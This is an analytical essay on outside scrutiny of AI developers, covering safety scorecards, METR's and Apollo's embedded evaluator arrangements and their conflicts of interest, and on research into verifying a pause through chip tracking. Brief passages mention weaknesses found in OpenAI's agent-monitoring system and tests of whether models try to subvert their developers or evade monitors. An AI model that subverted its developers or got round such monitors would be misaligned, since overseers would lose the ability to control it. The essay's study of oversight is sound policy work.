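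A good grade for the text of a company's safety framework is weak evidence about the company's conduct. A company could keep a vague promise perfectly by deciding that its model's help is not yet substantial, or honour a precise promise with filters that a persistent amateur can evade. The text is also by far the easiest part to grade.

### Scorecards based on public evidence

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, four of them on safety frameworks. The evidence came from company documents, research papers, news reports and an optional company survey. Seven volunteer experts gave the grades.

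| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition to a C, missing the 2.3 needed for a C+ by 0.02. Large gaps are more informative. On frameworks, the four big American developers all scored higher than the three Chinese companies and Mistral, the only European company.

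The panel also criticised the leaders, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. According to one comment, this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The reviewers could see the retreat because the old and new texts are public, but they had only leaks and news reports from which to judge whether Anthropic had followed the old text while it was in force.

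The panel's knowledge depends partly on companies' cooperation. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the survey for the first time. Their answers are still the companies' own accounts, and the panel cannot check them against company logs.

The institute also has its own views on AI, and in 2023 it organised a well-known open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the non-profit that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. OpenAI could fairly object to her role, although she was one of seven reviewers and OpenAI still came second. No developer pays for the index, so any bias would probably be towards harshness.

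SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35% and OpenAI second with 33%, and no company did better than "weak". *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%. The frameworks commonly lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a clear point at which development would stop.

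Leaders of SaferAI are among the paper's authors, so the two sets of scores amount to one team's judgement. The most useful number in either is 52%, the score a company could reach now by copying what other companies already do. The remaining 48% covers what none of them does yet. But a company could score 100% without following its framework.

AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024 and ran mostly by himself, has stopped. Reading frameworks takes little enough effort that one person can do it, so the work can also end when that person moves on to something else.

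### Reviews that draw on private evidence

METR has had more inside access to developers than the groups that publish scorecards. It began as a team at the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. Its early role was smaller than many people assumed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had piloted informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which had given it some private access and computing credits, but had no formal arrangements with any of them.

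By early 2026, outside assessment had moved closer to inspection. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would pursue goals of their own. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a favorable report is complete or has had unfavorable findings removed.

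Anthropic's framework now relies on risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed one report's chapter on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the update.

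METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence METR received through private access, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This is much more than a scorecard panel sees, but it is still mostly documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, so the method depends on the company being honest and thinking to mention whatever matters.

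### The charge against METR's funders

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could verify safety practices and report incidents. He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to doing this unilaterally. Two days later, Bass (2026), a Substack author, wrote a long post on X calling METR part of an "Anthropic Network" and asking Congress to investigate. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

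Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, and Bass says they make up most of its portfolio. Bass also says Good Ventures is the overwhelming funder of METR and of many groups that warn about AI. He concludes that METR can't afford a fall in Anthropic's value and that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll".

Only the first link is reasonably well supported. Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation. Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is the value of 0.8% of Anthropic in May 2026, and Protos reports that Forbes gave 0.8% as an upper limit. Good Ventures' latest tax filing showed $10.1 billion of assets, so even if that figure excluded the shares, they would have made up about 43% of the combined total. At the flotation price in November, the same stake would have made up more than half.

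The link to METR is much weaker. METR names its main supporters, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving aren't named. The list ends with "many others", so they may have given something, but METR is unlikely to have thanked individual donors by name and left out a dominant funder.

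Some of Moskovitz's money may still reach METR indirectly. METR acknowledges grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to which he now contributes. Open Philanthropy also used to fund the Alignment Research Center, where METR started. These connections fall far short of what Bass claimed.

METR is not on AI developers' payroll in any ordinary sense. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* states that it can't take gifts made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote under the forum name elizabethbarnes that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations.

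These rules may become harder to apply once Anthropic's employees can give away more of their shares. METR takes money from pooled funds, including one run by Longview Philanthropy. If an Anthropic engineer gives shares to a pool and its managers choose METR, the engineer has not directed the gift, but its size still depends partly on Anthropic's share price. METR could ask its pooled funders how much of their money comes from developers' staff and publish the answer.

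Bass's critics and supporters both cite METR's recent fundraising. Protos reports $71 million in new commitments over six months, and El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* says METR announced the figure in August. The $71 million is more than Longview gave to the whole field in 2025. Protos also annualizes it to $142 million, which assumes that METR will raise as much again in the next six months and that none of the commitments covers several years.

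A large funding total could make METR more or less independent, depending on how many donors it came from. METR could risk displeasing any one of ten donors who each gave $7 million, but not one who gave $60 million. Its list of supporters doesn't include amounts. Barnes explained that METR needs so much because judging developers' safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for the developers, and METR has to compete with what the developers pay.

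The clearest benefit METR accepts from the companies it assesses is free use of their models. It receives what it calls "significant free tokens" (companies charge for model use by the token) and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for evaluations are hard to object to, since an inspector shouldn't have to buy what it inspects. Free tokens for METR's everyday engineering are closer to a subsidy, and a developer could withdraw them. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for its engineering tokens itself, or at least publish what they are worth.

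### Friends, staff and authority

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. This is a better case than Bass's, and it doesn't rely on share prices.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would have to decline to audit someone they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the same rules applied. He also praises METR for its candour.

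El Destape notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that Paul Christiano led the centre where METR began. White House adviser David Sacks has also questioned METR's links to people and investors connected to Anthropic.

The shared-belief explanation applies here too. A METR researcher with friends at Anthropic is unlikely to hide a disaster for them, but might accept "we're working on it" from someone they trust when an assessor without those friendships would have asked for a date. The usual remedy, appointing assessors from outside the circle, is difficult because almost everyone who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one has either worked at a developer or trained alongside people who do. METR could do more to keep researchers off assignments that involve close friends, but it probably could not staff a team with no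 personal ties to the developers.

Gyges's complaint about authority seems the most serious of the three, because no hiring policy can fix it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. But Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its evaluators and dismiss them after an awkward report. Protos reports that a September agreement with METR was to last eight weeks.

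### Evaluators who sell their services

METR refuses developers' money and so relies on donors. Other evaluators charge developers for their work, which creates more familiar conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay for their work, as in larger and older industries. Companies pay their own financial auditors, for example, although since the Enron scandal American law has limited the other services that auditors may sell to the same clients.

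*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the most useful projects in AI security, based on an expert workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. RAND, a research institute, produced it with Irregular, a company that tests and audits frontier developers' systems for a fee. Two of the ranked projects involve work that Irregular sells. "Develop assessment and auditing protocols" came seventh for importance, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would, came second for cost-effectiveness.

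According to the disclosure statement, three of the authors work for Irregular, and two of them are co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop, and the company may profit if governments and developers adopt the recommendations. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full statement and asked them whether the method could have favoured the people with a stake in it, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organisations the recommendations could affect.

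These safeguards work well against recommendations that the evidence doesn't support, but less well at catching projects that the interviews never brought up. The disclosed interest is also only part of the problem. A company that sells audits gains when there are more audits, which the public may want too. It also gains when clients come back, and a client may not return to a firm that embarrassed it. Demand for audits matters more for the agenda, while repeat business would matter more for an actual assessment of OpenAI's or Anthropic's framework.

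Charities can fund evaluators that are independent of developers, but a handful of funders then decide which evaluators exist. Developers can pay instead, but the evaluators then have an incentive to please them. A levy on all the big developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would avoid both problems but would require a law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic carried out Amodei's promise on 15 October 2026. Boero's (2026) *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six people from METR had moved in with access comparable to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that they have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design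 of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

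METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, just after the Hugging Face attack, for a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes escorted visits and laptops that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses in the system. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

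In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of that promise, because the evaluators get the access each project needs rather than an employee's general access. He hopes the pilot will lead to more.

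What evaluators may publish varies a great deal:

| Evaluator and company | Size | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Two people, three weeks | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions |
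| Apollo at OpenAI, autumn | Six people, four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI received a 61-page report from the summer pilot, while the public got only the summary. Apollo's terms are a clear improvement, except that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the engineer's account.

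This matters most for checking whether a company kept to its framework, since companies usually break such promises in meetings and messages. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are well worth testing, but they don't cover whether OpenAI followed its own rules. Amodei's proposal for Anthropic does include checking that the company keeps its commitments, so the work of METR's six people is the more important experiment.

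In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up, because they will have an employee's volume of documents to read while also designing their own tests. Large banks, by comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. Krell would still rather have the six than nobody, and another security specialist quoted in the article called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

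Companies have a legitimate reason to limit publication. Details that show whether a model is dangerous may also show a competitor how to build it, and an evaluator who works at OpenAI one month could be at Google the next. But companies can also use control over publication to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the talks. METR's right to contest a redaction publicly, without revealing the redacted material, addresses the problem of unexplained redactions about as well as a private agreement can.

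Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company's evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard on shares and finances, but its operational independence is arguable because of the free tokens it receives. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a harder case because it has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, so it earns money when Claude sells. Critics have focused far more on METR, which has no such deal.

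### Promises and laws

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord may matter most for xAI, which did not take part in METR's pilot and had failed the AI Safety Index two months earlier. For Anthropic, it added little to what Amodei had already promised. It may even have given OpenAI an easier promise to keep than Altman's pledge, since thezvi points out that the company presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the pledge.

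Governments could require developers to have an independent assessor, but none of those that Casper and colleagues compared in early 2025 had fully done so. California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires large developers to publish a framework and describe how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. As passed, it did not require them to use outside evaluators. Legislators in Illinois and California have since considered legislation on audits.

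An audit law fixes Gyges's problem of authority only if it specifies whether the auditor reads documents or interviews staff, whether the company can replace an auditor it dislikes, and whether the public can see the result. A law that let each company choose and pay an auditor to confirm privately that a framework exists would be weaker than METR's existing arrangement with Anthropic.

### Whether the question is still neglected

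A twice-yearly index and a ratings organisation now grade the text of developers' safety frameworks. There is also an academic grading method with 65 criteria, as well as careful readings of individual frameworks, such as Williams and Freund's reading of Anthropic's, so another scorecard of published documents would add little.

Work that requires access inside the companies is still scarce, though much less so than a year ago. Disclosure and auditing made up only 0.4% of the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted up to March 2025. By late 2026, METR had six people inside Anthropic and Apollo was assembling a team of six for OpenAI. That is one outsider for every seven or eight of the developers' own technical safety staff in the 2025 census. This might be a reasonable ratio for an audit if the outsiders were there permanently and at every company, but so far they are only running pilots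 at two.

Developers and evaluators have disagreed about what held independent assessment back. In an old forum argument, someone at Anthropic wrote that demanding a proper audit was unrealistic because no third party was then capable of one. METR's side replied that developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity, especially for modest steps such as letting an evaluator observe.

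The events of 2026 favour METR's side of this. Only 33 days passed between Amodei's proposal and the announcement that METR's team was on site. METR had grown by then and had its $71 million, so capacity was part of the explanation. But since access followed within five weeks of Amodei's decision, the obstacle was largely his to remove. On this evidence, developers' interests explain this question better than a shortage of money or talent does, though guarding trade secrets is an interest most people would accept.

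Muehlhauser's list of projects for Coefficient included both a scorecard and more auditors, but the Future of Life Institute runs the main scorecard, and METR does not list Coefficient as a supporter. METR may be better off without Coefficient's money, given how Bass's post spread on the basis of a much weaker connection. Coefficient could still fund auditors who have no friends at Constellation, and whether it does would be a useful test of Muehlhauser's list.

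## Who studies how a pause would work

METR's team can work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. Verifying a pause in frontier AI development would be harder, since each party would have to be confident that its rivals, including those in other countries, were also complying. A pause can be a complete halt or a deliberate slowdown, and it can cover one company, one country or the whole world. Negotiators who had to invent the details during a crisis would probably settle for whatever was quickest to write down, so somebody needs to work them out beforehand.

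### Research on a pause and campaigns for one

Whether there should be a pause and how one would work are separate questions. An engineer who thinks a pause would be a mistake could still figure out how inspectors would count chips. People confuse the two questions partly because some organisations address both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has done much of the detailed research on how a pause could work. It also promotes a book arguing that superintelligence, AI far better than people at all mental tasks, would kill everyone if anybody built it with today's methods.

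American charity law treats the two activities differently. Donors to a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can deduct their gifts, but the charity can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit if its main purpose is social welfare, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations such as Good Ventures rarely fund 501(c)(4) organisations, and neither do most company schemes that match employees' gifts.

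A foundation can legally pay for research on a pause. Nonpartisan analysis doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a firm conclusion, as long as it presents the facts fairly and doesn't urge readers to press their legislators. Charities can also campaign publicly, as PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), does by organising protests. A foundation that avoids the subject is therefore more likely to be worried about its reputation than about the law, since funding a study of how to halt AI can look like support for halting it.

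### What a plan has to settle

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, helped start the discussion in December 2022 with an essay called *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people who feared AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down, and pointed out that societies had held back other tempting technologies, such as human cloning. She did not propose a design for a slowdown. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI development above a set amount of computing.

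MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since produced a much fuller design. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the most dangerous AI development and lets people keep using the AI they already have. Any such plan has to answer five questions:

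- What triggers the pause?
- What exactly has to stop?
- How do the parties check on one another?
- What ends it?
- What does it cost, and who bears the cost?

Scher and colleagues don't want to wait for a trigger, because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, inspectors would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. They would also have to do this once a model can do AI research, because it could find ways to make up for a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues wrote this in November 2025. By September 2026, Amodei thought that AI had begun to help build its own successors, so a plan drafted now may need the more intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

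Other plans would pause later. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In this scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume development in 2040. Pausing later gives people more of the benefits of AI, but requires them to recognise the right moment when it comes.

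MIRI's draft would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations in total, where an operation is a single calculation by a chip. An international body would have to approve and monitor any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train a model like it again under these limits.

The draft also bans some research, though Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²³ after five years, and developers could train it legally. The ban would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars. To check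 compliance, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Under the plan, the pause would end when the dangers had passed, which might mean several years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. This could take decades. These conditions are the vaguest part of the plan, and requiring consensus would let a small group of stubborn sceptics delay the restart for years. But a fixed end date could end the pause before anyone had solved the problem.

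Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a pause the world would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspections could leak secrets. They add that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but they think an AI race would concentrate power more.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the cost to customers. In its scenario, a company first puts all its computing into safety research and then does the development it would have done anyway. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and the result also depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The calculation is more useful for showing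 what a cost estimate would need than as an estimate.

### Counting chips

The third question, how the parties check on one another, has had the most technical attention. MIRI's main study of it is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). They recommend keeping track of AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because a developer could spread a training run over many small sites, whereas very few companies can make the chips. A basic version of the scheme has four steps:

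1. Each country declares its AI chips. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none can leave unnoticed.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.
3. Each data centre logs what its chips do. Inspectors pick some of the logged jobs and run them again, in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the log is honest.
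4. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that they haven't been able to check and work out whether these would be enough for a banned training run.

The last step is hard because even a small unconfirmed part of the log could leave room for a banned run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half its top speed. In a year they do roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 300 times the limit in MIRI's draft. If inspectors confirmed 99% of the log, the remaining 1% would still be enough for three banned runs. They would have to account for about 99.7% of the chip-hours to rule out even one.

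Scher and Thiergart therefore favor the cruder method of limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have very fast internal connections but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the company's code, and customers could keep using the chatbot.

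MIRI's draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about half a million dollars, outside a monitored site. At the speed above, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such groups could do it in a week if their owner could make them work together, so better methods for training across sites would weaken the scheme.

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but Scher and Thiergart thought most of the other methods needed years of research first. One of the more promising is a tamper-proof processor that sits beside each AI chip and records what the chip does. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until such devices exist, governments would have to accept far more intrusive inspections. Gan cites an argument that arms control is rare because the openness that proves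 a country is complying can also expose its secrets.

Organisations other than MIRI work on verification. RAND researchers had already discussed limits on connections between chips, the Center for a New American Security has published work on secure chips, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a review of verification in 2025. This work could also help governments enforce ordinary domestic rules on AI, so an organisation can study verification without taking a position on a pause.

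### Whether computing power piles up

Critics of a pause say that it would stop training but not chip purchases. When it ended, developers could use all the chips they had bought in the meantime, and AI would advance suddenly instead of gradually.

Suppose the computing available for the biggest training run grows fivefold every year. Without a pause, developers train a model with 5 times today's computing next year and one with 25 times the year after, so people have a year to find out what is wrong with the first. With a two-year pause, developers go straight from today's computing to 25 times as much. If researchers also cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, the effective jump is 225-fold.

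| Growth in computing during the pause | Jump after two years, research halted | Jump after two years, research continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 25 times | 225 times |
| 4 times a year | 16 times | 144 times |
| 2 times a year | 4 times | 36 times |

The table shows why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as training, and how much depends on investment. Developers buy chips both to train bigger models and to serve customers. A pause would remove only the first reason, so growth would probably slow, though nobody knows by how much. Investors who expected the pause to end soon might keep buying to be ready.

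*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how far a slowdown in compute spending would delay AI progress. In its main scenario, OpenAI's computing power grows more slowly, and AI that can complete month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates assume that AI cannot speed up its own progress much without more chips, and they rely on a slower trend than METR has measured since, so the four-year delay is more informative than the dates.

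In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing, so 25 times the computing makes research only 5 times as fast. That is still a big jump, and progress could speed up further if AI is doing much of the research by then.

The jump isn't inevitable, because the agreement that starts a pause can also control how it ends. If the limit on training runs rises fivefold a year after the restart, as fast as training runs would have grown without a pause, developers follow the path they would have taken, two years late. They always own 25 times more computing than they may use for one training run, but they never get to use the whole surplus at once. The limit could instead rise tenfold a year to let developers eventually use up the surplus, and it would catch up with the available computing after a little over four and a half years.

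Gan makes the same point in terms of a company's own resources. In his scenario, where computing doubles every six months, a company that restarts a year late can follow its old path with one eighth of its computing instead of half. In the fivefold example, after two years, it would need only 2%. It could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Inspections would have to continue after the pause, though, since any company that secretly used more than its 2% could get far ahead of the others.

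The growing surplus of chips also makes cheating faster while the pause lasts. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, one country starts six months behind the other. If it cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, because the leader would have stopped producing new ideas for it to copy. If it cheated after two years of growth in computing, it would need less than six months. As the pause continues, the other side therefore has less time to notice and respond, and has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating.

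Gan calculates how long both countries would still gain more from the agreement than the monitoring costs them:

| Conditions | How long the pause holds |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

The two-year pause fails in the basic example and succeeds in the next two. Plan A's five-year pause is longer than any of the three examples allows. Gan chose the countries' payoffs himself and calls the figures illustrative, so the exact months mean little. But if the reasoning is right, how long a pause can last depends on research that makes monitoring cheaper, and a limit on chip production would also help. Scher and colleagues considered the option of destroying existing chips, which might force a cheater to spend a decade rebuilding,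 but decided against it so that people could keep using today's AI.

The accumulation of computing power is therefore a serious problem for a badly designed pause but a manageable one if the exit is planned. This is a better argument for researching how a pause would work than for giving up on the idea.

### Who pays for the work

Michael Dickens, a donor who reviewed AI policy and advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2025, concluded that policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research. A 2026 forum post went further and urged donors to move their money from research charities to groups that lobby. Its author counted 158 grants from Coefficient's AI fund in 2025 and thought only three were for policy. MATS, a training programme for researchers, had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient. The AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the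 federal government, while the group the author called the biggest safety lobbying group spent $310,000.

The author also calculated that someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity saves $341,250 in tax, so a gift of $658,750 to a lobbying group would cost them the same. The author thought the smaller gift would do more good, since companies don't have to adopt safety techniques that the law doesn't require.

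The count of three was too low. A reader listed five more policy grants of over $1 million each, including ones to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Center for a New American Security and GovAI. The author agreed that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method, but said the main aim had been to find lobbying groups. Another reader thought the important distinction was between research and advocacy, not between types of charity, because 501(c)(3) charities that campaign are also short of money. The comparison with industry is uneven too, because the $100 million covers every AI-related issue, including chip exports.

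A more basic objection is that lobbying for a pause depends on research into how it would work. A lobbyist who urges a senator to support a verified halt will soon be asked who counts the chips and what happens when the halt ends. If nobody has funded work on those questions, the lobbyist won't have answers, however large the lobbying budget. The post treats research as well funded, which is true of technical safety research but not obviously of research on a pause.

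Research on how a pause would work can miss out on funding even from people who want a pause. Dickens, for example, thinks a global ban on superintelligence is the least bad plan available, though he admits he has no strong argument for that and doesn't expect it to succeed. But he prefers advocacy to policy research, and his favourite charity for tax-deductible gifts in 2025 was PauseAI US. Donors who support a pause may think the public needs persuading first, and those who oppose one have little reason to fund research on how it would work.

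Different funders seem to support different parts of this research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor favours speed limits and off-switches, offered to match up to $1.3 million of donations to MIRI in 2025. MIRI planned to spend its money on publicity and meetings with officials as well as on its Technical Governance Team, so the sum for pause research was smaller. Coefficient funded at least two organisations that have published on verification, the Oxford group and the Center for a New American Security. Both have broad programmes, and it is unclear how much of the money went to verification.

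This pattern fits Muehlhauser's list, which included technology for verifying agreements but no plan for a halt. Verification is also useful for export controls and ordinary regulation, so a funder that wants democracies to keep their lead in AI can comfortably pay for it. The questions of when to halt, when to restart and who bears the cost are useful mainly to people who might actually halt development. Funders seem to neglect these questions more because of their beliefs than their financial interests, though Coefficient's ties to Anthropic would encourage the same neglect.

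A shortage of talent is probably not the whole explanation either. One person with five or six years of lobbying experience commented on the 2026 post that they wanted to move into AI safety and had seen one or two suitable vacancies in the past year. That is a single case from Britain, and lobbying isn't research, but it runs against the usual complaint that funders can't find people.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

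In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to control the speed of AI progress as AI takes over more of its own development. This field lacks such research. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), their reason was that no single company could risk slowing down alone.

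The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Amodei. According to figures thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. The subject was clearly no longer taboo for employees.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter didn't ask anybody to slow down yet. thezvi considered this a strength, because people who disagree about the danger could still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger and was too hopeful that security measures and oversight could control a superintelligence. Both can be right, since a text that satisfied Soares would have had far fewer signatures. But the wording also made the letter easy for the companies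 to endorse, because they were supporting tools that the government would lead in developing and that might never be used.

The first detailed response came from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, about a week after the letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes domestic rules. Lifland and colleagues wrote that they had spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and that none was as well thought through as Plan A. It's encouraging that they could do this so quickly, but worrying that nobody had a finished set of tools ready when the most powerful companies in the field asked for them.

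Gan's paper on risk ceilings describes four options from the project:

- Developers stop improving their most capable models for a time and use all their computing to serve customers.
- Developers spend at least 70% of their computing on customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability.
- Developers do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old.
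- Outside assessors estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from each company, and the government caps it at, for example, 1% a month.

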